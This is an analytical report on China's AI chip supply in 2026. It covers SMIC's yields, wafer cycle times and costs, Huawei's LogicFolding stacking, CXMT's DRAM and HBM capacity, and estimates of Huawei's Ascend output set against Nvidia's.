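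Two months later, TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) proposed that Chinese companies could achieve reasonable yields, large volumes and a commercially viable product by using smaller dies with advanced packaging. The two analyses are compatible if the first is only about large dies. At 0.26 defects per square centimetre, a 400-square-millimetre die is almost three times as likely to work as an 800-square-millimetre one.

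Huawei's products support the second analysis. SMIC makes the Ascend 950PR on N+3, and Huawei sent samples to customers in January 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. SMIC can therefore make data-centre chip dies on N+3, but whether it can do so profitably is less clear. Packaging two dies together also adds a chance of failure and requires connections that a single die would not need.

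Low yields also threaten the plans of Cambricon, another Chinese AI chip designer that relies on SMIC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

### Eight months from wafer to accelerator

According to Tom's Hardware, JPMorgan estimates that SMIC and its packaging partners take about eight months to turn a new wafer into a packaged Ascend, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. The three months appear to leave out packaging, so the actual gap is smaller. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* breaks down the times.

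| Stage | SMIC and partners, Ascend 910C | TSMC, 7nm-class |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer processing | about 6 months | 90–100 days |
| Packaging | about 2 months | 30–60 days |
| Total | about 8 months | about 4–5 months |

The wafer stage takes about twice as long at SMIC. Multipatterning adds steps, but it cannot explain the whole difference, because TSMC's original 7nm process also relied on DUV machines and did not take that long. 3DTested suggests that SMIC may have slower tools, less automation or too few of the better scanners. If wafers spend much of the six months waiting for machines, SMIC could shorten the time by adding tools where the queues form. JPMorgan's 2025 estimate is for the 910C, so the time for the 950 may be different.

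A long production cycle slows learning, because engineers often have to change a step, wait for finished wafers and test them before they know whether yield has improved. They can do this about twice a year with a six-month cycle, compared with nearly four times at TSMC's pace. Fabs can shorten the wait by measuring wafers partway through the process or by rushing small test batches, so SMIC may learn at more than half TSMC's speed.

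Slower production also puts more wafers at risk when something goes wrong. A fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month has about 120,000 in progress if each takes six months, but only about 63,000 if each takes 95 days. If the final tests reveal a fault that arose early in the process, many of those wafers may already have it.

If accelerators are finished eight months after their wafers are started, only wafers started by the end of April become accelerators in the same calendar year. SemiAnalysis projects that SMIC's advanced capacity will grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If the later figures are also for year-end and growth is steady, capacity averages 70,000 wafers a month in 2027. But the accelerators finished that year come from wafers started between May 2026 and April 2027, when capacity averages about 58,000. A forecast that ignored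 the lag would therefore overstate 2027 output by about a fifth.

### What a wafer costs

SMIC does not publish the cost of its advanced wafers, and the available estimates are only relative to TSMC's costs. In 2023, Patel and colleagues estimated that making a 5nm-class chip without EUV would raise lithography costs by 55 to 60 per cent. Lithography was about 30 per cent of the cost of processing such a wafer, so the total processing cost would rise by only about 20 per cent, not counting any loss of yield.

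TrendForce's later report, *SMIC Reported to Complete 5nm Chips by 2025* (2025), was more pessimistic. It cited unnamed industry sources who said that SMIC's 5nm wafers might cost up to 50 per cent more than TSMC's and have a third of the yield. The same sources expected Huawei to use the process for the 910C, but SemiAnalysis described the Ascend dies of 2025 as 7nm. The yield figure is also hard to use without a die size, because the gap in yield between two processes widens as dies get larger.

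The 20 per cent estimate is easier to check, because Patel and colleagues show how they reached it. Yield probably affects the cost of a chip more than wafer cost does. With a defect density of 0.07, half of SMIC's alleged figure, TSMC would get a yield of about 76 per cent on a 400-square-millimetre die. If SMIC's wafers cost 20 per cent more than TSMC's, each working SMIC die would cost about 1.6 times as much as TSMC's if SMIC's defect density were 0.14, and 2.6 times as much if it were 0.26. If the wafers cost 50 per cent more, the multiples would be 2.0 and 3.2.

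Cost also influences which chips SMIC makes. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that SMIC devoted a relatively small share of its advanced capacity to the Ascend because phone processors made better business sense. At 0.26 defects per square centimetre, a wafer gives about 320 working dies the size of the Kirin 9020 but only 14 of the Ascend 910C's large dies. A government that wants more AI chips can accept the lower return from each wafer.

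### LogicFolding

Because SMIC can no longer shrink its transistors quickly, Huawei has begun to stack them. Its LogicFolding technique splits a circuit between two dies bonded face to face, so some signals can take a short vertical path instead of a long wire across the chip. Huawei first used it in the Kirin 9050 Pro phone processor, launched in October 2026.

*Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (He, 2026) describes how Huawei aligns two wafers, presses them together and heats them until their insulating surfaces fuse and the copper pads on each side join. The Kirin's pads are 1.5 micrometres apart and form about 50 million connections, of which 10 to 15 per cent carry signals. Huawei hopes to reduce the spacing to 0.72 micrometres within three years, to match the pitch of the chip's top layer of wiring.

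Huawei's folded chip has 119 million transistors per square millimetre of silicon, fewer than the 155 million of its predecessor, the Kirin 9030 Pro. Huawei's own figure is 238 million, 55 per cent above the Kirin 9030 Pro's, because it counts the transistors on both dies but the area of only one. Each die measures about 121 square millimetres, IT之家 reports, so the chip uses about 241 square millimetres of silicon, compared with about 140 for its predecessor. Folding fits more transistors into the same space in a phone or package, but it does not fit more on each wafer, as a finer process does, so it does not relieve a shortage of wafers.

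Huawei aims to match the transistor density of a 1.4nm-class process by 2031. It projects 400 million transistors per square millimetre for that year, but Ahmad and Wagner calculate 295 million from its roadmap using the Bohr metric, which they also apply to other foundries' processes. Other companies can stack dies too, and Ahmad and Wagner calculate a theoretical 460 million for AMD's MI450X accelerator in 2026, counting both layers in the same way.

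It is also uncertain how much logic the Kirin stacks on other logic. He writes that Huawei redesigned the main processing blocks to occupy both layers, although it folded only selected paths. But a teardown found that the lower die is mostly cache and input/output circuits (Downing, 2026, *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*). Cache is easier to stack than logic because it produces less heat and can include spare rows to replace faulty ones.

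**Yield.** A fab that bonds whole wafers cannot pair good dies with good dies, as Huawei can when it places dies side by side. Each die is bonded to whichever one lies opposite, and both have to work. At the two defect densities in the table, 71 or 53 per cent of the Kirin's stacks would work, before counting bonding failures. A single die of 241 square millimetres would have the same yield, though spare rows in the cache should raise the yield of the stacks.

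The losses would be much worse for an accelerator. At 0.26 defects per square centimetre, only 12 per cent of stacks made from two 400-square-millimetre dies would work, and only 1 to 2 per cent of those made from two 800-square-millimetre dies. Huawei could avoid some of this loss by testing individual dies and bonding only the good ones to a wafer. But he says this method aligns the pads less accurately, so they have to be further apart.

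Huawei has not published the yield of the folded Kirin. *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones* (Chu, 2026) reports that only the Pro Max, of the three main Mate 90 phones, has the chip. A commentator cited by IT之家 took this as a sign that packaging yield may still be low, but the evidence is weak because phone makers often keep their best processor for the most expensive model.

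**Heat.** Huawei's measurements show that, for the same work, the folded chip's AI processing block uses 66 per cent less power than its predecessor's, and its graphics block 58 per cent less. Part of the saving comes from adding cores and running them at a lower voltage. At full speed, though, the main blocks produce more heat per square millimetre than the predecessor's. Data-centre accelerators run hard for long periods and draw hundreds of watts, while a phone processor draws perhaps 10, so the phone results are a poor guide to whether a folded Ascend would stay cool.

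China has most of what it needs to bond two layers. YMTC, a Chinese maker of flash storage, already uses the technique, and Epoch AI found that export controls do not cover most of the bonding and polishing tools. The controls do, however, cover some of the equipment for etching and filling the vertical connections through the silicon, and that equipment becomes more important with three or more layers.

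Epoch AI expects the first folded Ascend, the 990, in 2030. The 960, 970 and 980 come before it and do not use folding, while Huawei refines the technique on phone processors. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Huawei moved the Ascend 960DT forward by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027. The 960DT is unfolded, so releasing it earlier does not solve the problem of stacking much larger dies at an acceptable yield.

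## How much DRAM and high-bandwidth memory China can make

The memory maker CXMT should have capacity for about 350,000 DRAM wafers a month at the end of 2026, according to *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026). That is almost as much as Micron, the largest American memory maker. But CXMT uses less than a tenth of this capacity for HBM, the stacked memory that most AI accelerators need, and most of the HBM it makes does not work.

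### How DRAM generations get their names

A DRAM cell stores one bit as electric charge in a capacitor. A transistor connects the capacitor to a bitline, which carries the charge in and out. A wordline running across the bitlines switches the transistor on. Memory makers label recent DRAM generations 1x, 1y, 1z, 1a, 1b and 1c, from oldest to newest. Micron writes the last three as 1-alpha, 1-beta and 1-gamma.

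Analysts compare DRAM generations by a feature size, F, which they calculate from the area of one cell. In CXMT's fourth-generation process, G4, the wordlines are 41.7nm apart and the bitlines 47.9nm apart, so a cell covers about 2,000 square nanometres. Dividing by 7.8, a factor that depends on the cell layout, and taking the square root gives an F of 16nm. The table's measurements of the first three processes are from Choe (2025) of TechInsights. The G5 pitch is twice the half-pitch CXMT announced in September 2026.

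| CXMT process | Active-area pitch | Wordline pitch | Bitline pitch | F | Equivalent generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 45.0 nm | 61.0 nm | 72.0 nm | 23.8 nm | 2y |
| G3 | 34.0 nm | 46.6 nm | 54.2 nm | 18.0 nm | 1x |
| G4 | 29.8 nm | 41.7 nm | 47.9 nm | 16.0 nm | 1z |
| G5 | 23.9 nm | not published | not published | not published | 1a (expected) |

### Patterning DRAM without EUV

The active areas, the small islands of silicon that hold the transistors, have the finest pitch in the array. Double patterning was enough for G1. For G3 it would have required a printed pitch of 68nm, which is too fine for an immersion scanner, so CXMT has probably needed quadruple patterning (SAQP) for this layer since G3. G5's pitch is still above SAQP's limit of about 19nm, so CXMT has some room to shrink it further.

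DRAM suits spacer patterning better than logic does because its array consists of regular lines. A fab still has to cut the active-area lines into islands. A SemiWiki article about a 28nm-pitch active area suggests that an immersion scanner might make the cuts in every row with a single diagonal pattern. The article presents this as a better option than EUV, which is prone to random printing defects in features this small.

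The cost rises as more layers need extra patterning. If G5's wordlines and bitlines shrank in the same proportion as its active areas, the wordline pitch would be about 33nm and the bitline pitch about 38nm. The wordlines would then also need SAQP, and the bitlines would be at the practical limit of double patterning. CXMT has not confirmed these pitches, but shrinking both by 20 per cent would fit about 55 per cent more cells in the same area, which is consistent with the company's figure of at least 50 per cent more dies per wafer than G4.

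The circuits around the array are harder to pattern in one respect, because their lowest wires bend and vary in spacing. Fabs have patterned these wires by stitching two exposures together. In *Self-Aligned Spacer Patterning for Minimum Pitch Metal in DRAM*, Chen (2025) says this will not work below a 40nm pitch and proposes spacers instead. Some features need multipatterning even with EUV. Das, Sah and colleagues (2022) used two EUV masks to make contact holes and pillars at a 32nm pitch.

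Nobody has published how many immersion exposures CXMT uses per DRAM wafer, but the number of scanners needed for each exposure can be estimated. At the ideal rate of 148,500 exposures a month per scanner, adding one immersion exposure to each of 350,000 wafers a month takes 2.4 more scanners, or nearly five at half that rate. If each wafer needs 20 immersion exposures, which is only an assumption, CXMT would need 47 scanners at the ideal rate or 94 at half of it. China has 300 to 350 immersion scanners in total.

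Micron made its 1-beta generation, two steps beyond 1z, without EUV, according to TechInsights' *Revolutionary 32 Gb DRAM Chip*. But Micron could buy any other tool it wanted, while American controls keep some of the best equipment from CXMT. Wang and colleagues think CXMT can follow Micron's path in theory but will have more trouble with design and yield.

### CXMT's processes and those of its rivals

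CXMT announced on 20 September 2026 that G5 had entered mass production. The first products are two 24-gigabit memory chips for phones and portable electronics (Zhang and Tao, 2026, *Chinese chipmaker CXMT's 5th-generation memory-chip platform enters mass production*). The capacitors are 45 times as tall as they are wide, so progress depends on etching and deposition as well as printing. All these figures come from the company, which has not said how many G5 wafers it makes.

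G5 is probably less advanced than its half-pitch of 11.95nm suggests. Half-pitch is smaller than F, the feature size (G4 has an active-area half-pitch of 14.9nm and an F of 16nm), so it can't be compared with the feature sizes of rival processes. Before the announcement, Wang and colleagues classed G5 as equivalent to 1a. That would put it one generation behind the processes the three leading makers were using in volume in April 2026, and two behind those they were introducing.

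| Maker | In volume, April 2026 | Being introduced | Wafers per month, end of 2026 (estimate) | EUV layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 1b | 1c | 720,000 | More than five planned for 1c |
| SK Hynix | 1b | 1c | 595,000 | Four in 1b, five or more in 1c |
| Micron | 1-beta | 1-gamma | 385,000 | None in 1-beta, one in 1-gamma |
| CXMT | 1y | 1z | 350,000 | None |

The processes come from *Fab Tracker April 2026* (2026), but its entry for CXMT looks out of date. Choe had found the 1z-class G4 in memory modules on sale by August 2025, and Wang and colleagues expected G4 to account for most of CXMT's output in 2026. The leaders are also moving quickly to newer processes. TrendForce cites a report that 1c made up about 13 per cent of SK Hynix's DRAM production in the second quarter of 2026 and would reach 34 per cent in the fourth.

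The Samsung plan comes from TrendForce and the SK Hynix layer counts from TweakTown's *SK hynix ramps 1c DRAM to 6 EUV layers*. Lee (2025) reports that Samsung later decided to use about 30 per cent fewer EUV layers than it had planned two or three years before, and quotes a company official as saying that people inside the company regretted adopting EUV in DRAM too hastily. Lacking EUV has therefore probably hindered CXMT less so far than it has hindered SMIC.

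### Total DRAM capacity

Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT could start about 265,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. They expect this to rise to 350,000 at the end of 2026, 420,000 at the end of 2027 and 500,000 at the end of 2028. CRN Asia's *China's memory makers are playing a long game and it's working* puts capacity at 290,000 at the end of 2025, up from 100,000 at the start of 2024. These two estimates for the end of 2025 differ by less than a tenth, so analysts agree much more closely on CXMT's capacity than on SMIC's.

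Some of the growth will come from tools CXMT already owns. According to Patel and colleagues, the company stockpiled years' worth of equipment in 2024 because it expected the United States to put it on the Entity List. *Fab Tracker April 2026* still described CXMT as unlisted, though its DRAM was close to the generation that American rules restrict.

Wafer capacity overstates CXMT's share of the world's memory output. Wang and colleagues expect the company to have 17 per cent of global DRAM wafer capacity in 2027 but to ship only 12 per cent of the bits. Its wafers would each produce about 30 per cent fewer bits than the world average because of older processes and lower yields. They also estimate that its cost per bit for DDR5, the standard memory in new computers, is more than 30 per cent above that of the three leaders. High memory prices still gave CXMT an operating margin of about 70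 per cent in the first quarter of 2026.

### From a DRAM wafer to an HBM stack

HBM starts as DRAM wafers, but turning them into finished stacks takes several more steps:

1. The fab makes a special DRAM die, larger than an ordinary one because it needs room for vertical connections and a much wider data interface.
2. An etch tool cuts deep, narrow holes into the silicon, and deposition tools line them and fill them with copper. These are the through-silicon vias (TSVs), which carry signals and power up and down the stack.
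3. Workers glue the wafer to a carrier for support, and a grinder thins it to about 50 micrometres, which exposes the copper from behind.
4. The manufacturer tests the dies, cuts up the wafer and discards the dies that fail.
5. A bonding machine stacks eight or more good dies on a base die, which connects the stack to the processor. Tiny solder bumps join the layers.

Export controls cover only part of this equipment. According to Epoch AI's list of stacking tools, they apply to Lam Research's TSV etchers but not to Tokyo Electron's. They also restrict a more advanced bonder for HBM3, but Patel and colleagues think older bonders can do the work more slowly at little extra cost. CXMT relies on Chinese packaging companies such as Tongfu, which face fewer controls than it does.

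Stacking takes experience as well as tools, because thin dies warp and crack, and heat builds up between the layers. Wang and colleagues consider stacking the main obstacle for CXMT. They assume that 35 per cent of the DRAM dies for its eight-layer HBM3 are functional and that 70 per cent of the stacks built from good dies survive, which gives an overall yield of about 25 per cent.

Testing dies before stacking them greatly increases the share of stacks that work. If CXMT stacked untested dies at a 35 per cent yield, only about one eight-die stack in 4,400 would have no bad dies. Testing removes the bad dies, but bonding losses still compound with each added layer. A 70 per cent yield over eight layers means that each layer succeeds about 95.6 per cent of the time. At the same rate, 59 per cent of twelve-layer stacks and 49 per cent of sixteen-layer stacks would work, and in practice taller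 stacks are also harder to bond.

### How many stacks one wafer makes

CXMT has not published the size of its HBM dies, so the size used here is an assumption. At G4's density, an ordinary 24-gigabit die would cover about 100 square millimetres. If the TSVs and wider interface add 50 per cent, the HBM die would cover 150 square millimetres, and about 420 would fit on a wafer. At a yield of 35 per cent, 147 dies would work, enough for 18 stacks of eight. If 70 per cent of the stacks survive assembly, the wafer would produce about 13 finished stacks of 24 gigabytes, or roughly 310 gigabytes in total.

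The same wafer could hold about 970 of the 16-gigabit DDR5 dies that Choe measured. At an assumed yield of 80 per cent, the working dies would store about 1,550 gigabytes, five times as much as the wafer would yield as HBM. Wang and colleagues say that, like for like, ordinary DRAM delivers more than three times as many bits per wafer as HBM. The ratio here is probably higher because it includes CXMT's poor HBM yields.

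Yield matters about as much as the number of wafers. SK Hynix's yield is around 70 per cent, according to sources cited in Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). At that overall yield, the wafer in the example would produce 37 stacks instead of 13.

### How much capacity goes to HBM

Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT used about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. They forecast 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028, which would raise HBM's share of CXMT's capacity from 2 per cent to 20 per cent. Digital Today reports that CXMT plans to use 60,000 wafers a month for HBM3 in 2026, double Wang and colleagues' forecast for that year.

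Even 30,000 looks high for working production at the end of 2026. In late October, Reuters' sources said CXMT would begin limited production of the more advanced HBM3E within two months, with yields of only 20 to 30 per cent. In testing, the chip's performance was closer to that of SK Hynix's older HBM3. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* had reported earlier that the company was already making HBM3E in small quantities, but this may refer to samples. Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (25 November 2026) reported that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume.

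At 13 stacks per wafer, 30,000 wafers a month would produce 390,000 stacks a month. The total for 2026 will be much lower than twelve times that, because the lines are still expanding and finished accelerators lag behind wafers by months. Patel and colleagues forecast in September 2025 that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026. At the same yield, that would take an average of about 13,000 wafers a month, which is plausible only if CXMT expanded HBM production steadily from the start of the year.

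CXMT has little commercial reason to hurry into HBM. Ordinary DRAM earns it higher margins and produces more bits per wafer, and its stock-market listing plans include no dedicated HBM project. Wang and colleagues assume that government pressure will make it shift capacity to HBM anyway, so their forecasts for 2027 and 2028 depend on policy as well as engineering.

Chinese companies other than CXMT make little HBM for now. Epoch AI models the Wuhan chipmaker XMC as producing a tenth as much HBM as CXMT. JHICC, in Fujian province, makes the older HBM2E on a limited scale, mainly for verification and niche uses, according to TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026). Tom's Hardware said in January that CXMT and XMC could both reach volume production of HBM3 in 2026 or 2027, but that assembly could limit supply even if they made enough suitable dies.

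### The foreign stockpile

China's AI chips have so far depended mostly on foreign HBM. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks before the US export controls of December 2024 took effect, according to Patel and colleagues. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them directly, including 7 million in the month between the controls' announcement and the compliance deadline. Samsung had stock to offer because it had struggled to sell its HBM to Western accelerator makers.

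Epoch AI assumes that each stack holds 16 gigabytes, for a total of 208 million gigabytes, and that Huawei received 80 per cent of that, or about 166 million. It estimates that Huawei's accelerators had used about 122 million gigabytes by the end of 2025, including memory lost in failed packages, leaving about 45 million, which it expects Huawei to use up in 2026. Patel and colleagues had expected shortages by the end of 2025.

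At the yields in the example, a CXMT line starting 30,000 HBM wafers a month would need about 22 months to make as many gigabytes as the original stockpile of 13 million stacks.

Some foreign HBM has probably continued to reach China illegally, but nobody outside the trade knows how much. Epoch AI's scenario for 2026, which it calls highly speculative, assumes enough smuggled HBM for a third as many Ascend 950DTs as domestic supply could support. The 950DT is the version of Huawei's accelerator that uses HBM. Reuters' sources say that HBM from unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price, which suggests that supply falls well short of demand. Downing notes that Huawei has not named the source of the HBM in its products.

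### The substitute in the Ascend 950PR

Huawei has avoided part of the shortage by designing an accelerator that probably does not need HBM. The Ascend 950PR has as much memory as the older 910C, 128 gigabytes, but half the bandwidth. Epoch AI thinks the memory is similar to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM used in phones. In a purported image of the chip, the memory modules appear to sit too far from the compute dies to be HBM. CXMT might have designed a custom memory for Huawei, so the exact type is uncertain.

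The lower bandwidth matters most when a language model is generating text. To produce each new token, or piece of text, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. If the weights take up 80 gigabytes, a 950PR moving 1.6 terabytes a second needs at least 50 milliseconds to read them, which limits it to 20 tokens a second for one user. A 950DT, at 4 terabytes a second, could produce up to 50. When a chip serves many users at once, it can read the weights once to produce a token for each of them, but it also has to read additional data for each user's text.

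Slower memory affects prefill, the stage that processes the user's prompt, less than it affects generating the response, because in prefill the chip processes many tokens each time it reads the weights. Huawei markets the 950PR for prefill and reserves scarce HBM for the 950DT. Patel and colleagues argued in 2025 that slower memory was unsuitable for training leading models with modern methods or for running them at large scale. Using the 950PR only for prefill partly addresses this objection, but means the chip cannot fully replace one with HBM.

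LPDDR takes far fewer wafers to make than the same amount of HBM. Huawei planned to ship 750,000 of its 950PR chips in 2026, which would need 96 million gigabytes of memory. If CXMT could make LPDDR at the same density and yield as the DDR5 in the example, that would take about 62,000 wafers, or five days of production at its expected capacity for the end of 2026. Making the same amount of HBM would take about 310,000 wafers, or more than ten months of production on a line that starts 30,000 wafers a month.

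### The gap with Nvidia

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia could have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei would get from Chinese makers. It expects that ratio to fall to 11 in 2028. Both figures account for yields and exclude the foreign stockpile, illicit supply and LPDDR.

Part of the remaining gap in 2028 comes from Huawei having fewer HBM wafers than Nvidia. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to have 12 per cent of the world's HBM wafer capacity that year. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will receive 65 per cent of CXMT's output and all of XMC's, while Nvidia will use 44 per cent of the world's supply. On those figures, Nvidia would have about five times as many HBM wafers as Huawei. Lower Chinese yields and the delay between starting a wafer and finishing an accelerator would account for most of the rest of the gap.

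More memory would narrow the gap in computing power more slowly than the gap in memory, because Nvidia's chips are also improving. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to get 2.7 times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte of HBM in 2026, and about 9 times as much in 2028. Multiplying these ratios by the gap in memory gives a gap in total computing power of roughly 200 times in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. The gap in memory bandwidth falls from 71 times to 32 times over the same period.

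In an optimistic case from Epoch AI, China can start 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030 and uses 30 per cent of them for HBM. Its HBM wafer capacity would be 18 times its level at the end of 2026. Huawei could then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, only 12 to 18 per cent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

Making 2 million DRAM wafers a month would require far more equipment than China has. The highest estimate Epoch AI cites for China's total DRAM capacity at the end of 2030 is 1.4 million wafers a month, and CXMT's projected total for the end of 2028 is 500,000. At an assumed 20 immersion exposures per wafer, 2 million wafers a month would take about 270 scanners running at their ideal rate, or 540 at half that rate. Even 270 is most of the immersion scanners China has now, and they are also needed to make logic chips.

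## How many AI accelerators result

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. The 2026 accelerators would together have the theoretical computing power of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4 per cent of the computing power Nvidia will ship. Most published figures are for Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips. These figures often differ less than they appear to, because some count dies and others count finished chips.

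### Dies, finished chips and H100-equivalents

In September 2025, Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026, and that output of the whole Ascend line would rise to as many as 1.6 million dies. Each 910C has two dies, so 600,000 of them would use 1.2 million. Huawei was also aiming to make 100,000 of a new four-die chip, which would use the other 400,000. The 1.6 million dies would make 700,000 finished chips.

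Some accounts of the plan reported the number of dies as the number of chips. A forum post by DanX, *invezz news on Huawei*, gives the target as 1.6 million Ascend AI chips, more than twice the real number. Bloomberg's total also includes dies that Huawei already had in stock, so it does not show how many SMIC would make that year.

Epoch AI's totals imply that a 910C is equivalent to about 0.8 of an H100, or 0.4 per die. If the four-die chip used similar dies, the whole plan would come to about 640,000 H100-equivalents.

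Some estimates disagree even when both are counted in dies. Bloomberg's sources put 910C production in 2025 at about 300,000, a third of which Huawei had reserved for its own cloud business and possibly some state-linked projects. Patel and colleagues estimated 653,000, out of 805,000 Ascends that year. If the other 152,000 were older 910Bs, which have one die each, their estimate comes to 1.46 million dies, while Bloomberg's sources gave a maximum of 1 million.

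Huawei said in September 2026 that customers had deployed more than 1,000 supernodes built from 910Cs, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). A supernode links many accelerators into one system, and the standard 910C version has 384. If all the deployed supernodes are that size, they contain at least 384,000 chips. That is more than Bloomberg's total for 2025, but it includes chips from 2026, so it is compatible with both estimates.

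### The die bank

Many of the dies in those early Ascends came from Taiwan. Patel and colleagues say Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in violation of US export controls, and they call this stock the die bank. Epoch AI says Huawei bought about $500 million of 7nm wafers in 2024 through a shell company called Sophgo.

The dies fit both the 910B and the 910C. If they all worked, they would be enough for 1.45 million 910Cs, or 1.16 million after packaging losses of 20 per cent.

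That is enough to account for everything Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues put shipments at 507,000 Ascends in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025. Those chips contain 2.0 to 2.2 million dies, and Huawei would have needed 2.5 to 2.8 million to allow for packaging losses. SMIC must have made some of them, because Patel and colleagues expected the die bank to last until about mid-2026. But the shipments alone don't prove that, so they are very weak evidence of how much Chinese fabs could produce.

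SMIC would have needed between 92,000 and 204,000 wafers to replace the 2.9 million dies in the die bank, or 8,000 to 17,000 wafers a month for a year. This assumes the defect densities of 0.14 to 0.26 per square centimetre used earlier for SMIC's N+2 process, at which a wafer yields only 14 to 31 working dies of the 910C's size.

TSMC may also have helped Huawei indirectly. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei used shell companies to have TSMC make its network switches and data-centre processors, including one on a 5nm process. If so, SMIC had more wafers left for Ascend dies than if it had made those chips too.

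### Where the 1.5 million chips come from

Epoch AI estimates 2026 production from the number of chips each source of memory could support. The last column below divides Epoch AI's total of 880,000 H100-equivalents among the chips, counting each Ascend 950 as about 0.5 H100-equivalents and each 910C as about 0.8.

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Lower-bandwidth memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
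| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

The evidence for each row is different. The 750,000 figure for the 950PR is a production target that Tom's Hardware reported, not a count of chips made. The chip entered mass production in March, according to Reuters' *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to jump at least 60% this year* (2026).

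For the 910C, Epoch AI estimates that the HBM left over from the 2024 stockpile could support 280,000 chips. It adds 150,000 chips because it thinks Huawei used smuggled HBM in 2025, saving some of the stockpile for 2026.

The smuggling estimates are the weakest part of the model. Two Samsung distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, face allegations of smuggling HBM to China. Epoch AI treats unusually high revenue at the two companies as smuggling income, converts it to gigabytes of memory at $15 each, and assumes that 80 per cent of the memory went to Huawei. Patel and colleagues, who exposed the alleged scheme, believed in September 2025 that it had stopped because the companies' revenues had returned to normal, but they did not rule out other routes.

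The estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may be too high for 2026. Huawei scheduled the 950DT for the fourth quarter, and Epoch AI itself describes CXMT and XMC as only beginning to increase HBM production. Without those chips, the total would fall to 1.26 million Ascends and 760,000 H100-equivalents. That is a drop of only a seventh in H100-equivalents, so the estimate depends more on the 950PR and the foreign stockpile than on Chinese HBM.

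The total of 1.5 million matches what Huawei expected to ship, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Epoch AI cites. Huawei's expected revenue fits less well. Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reports that Huawei expected AI chip revenue of about $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Dividing by Epoch AI's production figures gives an average of about $9,400 per chip in 2025 and $8,000 in 2026. That is a fall of 15 per cent in a year when, according to Tom's Hardware, the 950PR's price rose by about 20 per cent. Either Huawei will sell fewer than 1.5 million chips or its revenue will exceed $12 billion. Higher revenue is quite possible, because the forecast counted only orders received by the end of April. Chips that Huawei keeps for its own cloud business also lower the average.

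### The comparison with Nvidia

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, with a total computing power of 23 million H100-equivalents, up from 4.5 million chips in 2025. Nvidia would make about four times as many chips as Huawei, with 6.6 times the computing power per chip on average, so its total computing power would be about 26 times as large. Even at the ends of Epoch AI's confidence intervals most favourable to Huawei, Huawei would produce only 6 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

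Huawei trails Nvidia by less in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic speed. Its 950DT moves 4 terabytes a second, half as much as Nvidia's B300, but its peak speed in FP4, a low-precision number format, is less than a sixth of the B300's. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, about $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the B300, the two chips offer the same bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. Bandwidth often matters more than arithmetic speed for generating text, so the 950DT could be good value for that work.

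The comparison is with Nvidia's worldwide output, not with the computing power available to Chinese companies. These companies also own Nvidia chips from earlier years and rent others in data centres abroad. Leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek still train their models largely on Nvidia hardware but use more domestic chips to run them, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). But Nvidia's most advanced chips now reach China only in modest numbers, through smuggling. Demand is strong even for Huawei's older Ascend 910C, which had sold out in China by August, as Liang (2026) reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*.

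### The forecast that output would fall

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's production to drop in 2026. They thought the foreign HBM would run out by the end of 2025 and CXMT would make only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, down almost two-thirds from 805,000.

The arithmetic is roughly right. The estimate that a stockpile of 13 million stacks is enough for 1.6 million 910Cs implies about eight stacks per chip. At that rate, 2 million stacks would supply 250,000 chips if none were lost in packaging, or 200,000 at a packaging yield of 80 per cent.

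Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is at least five times as high, mainly because of the 950PR, which accounts for 750,000 of the additional chips. Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as a solution to the shortage. Huawei announced the 950 series later that month and went on to find plenty of buyers for a version with half the 910C's bandwidth. DeepSeek helped sales by optimising its V4 model, released in April 2026, for Huawei's chips.

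Foreign HBM also lasted longer than Patel and colleagues expected. In Epoch AI's total for 2026, about a third of the chips (510,000) use stockpiled or smuggled HBM.

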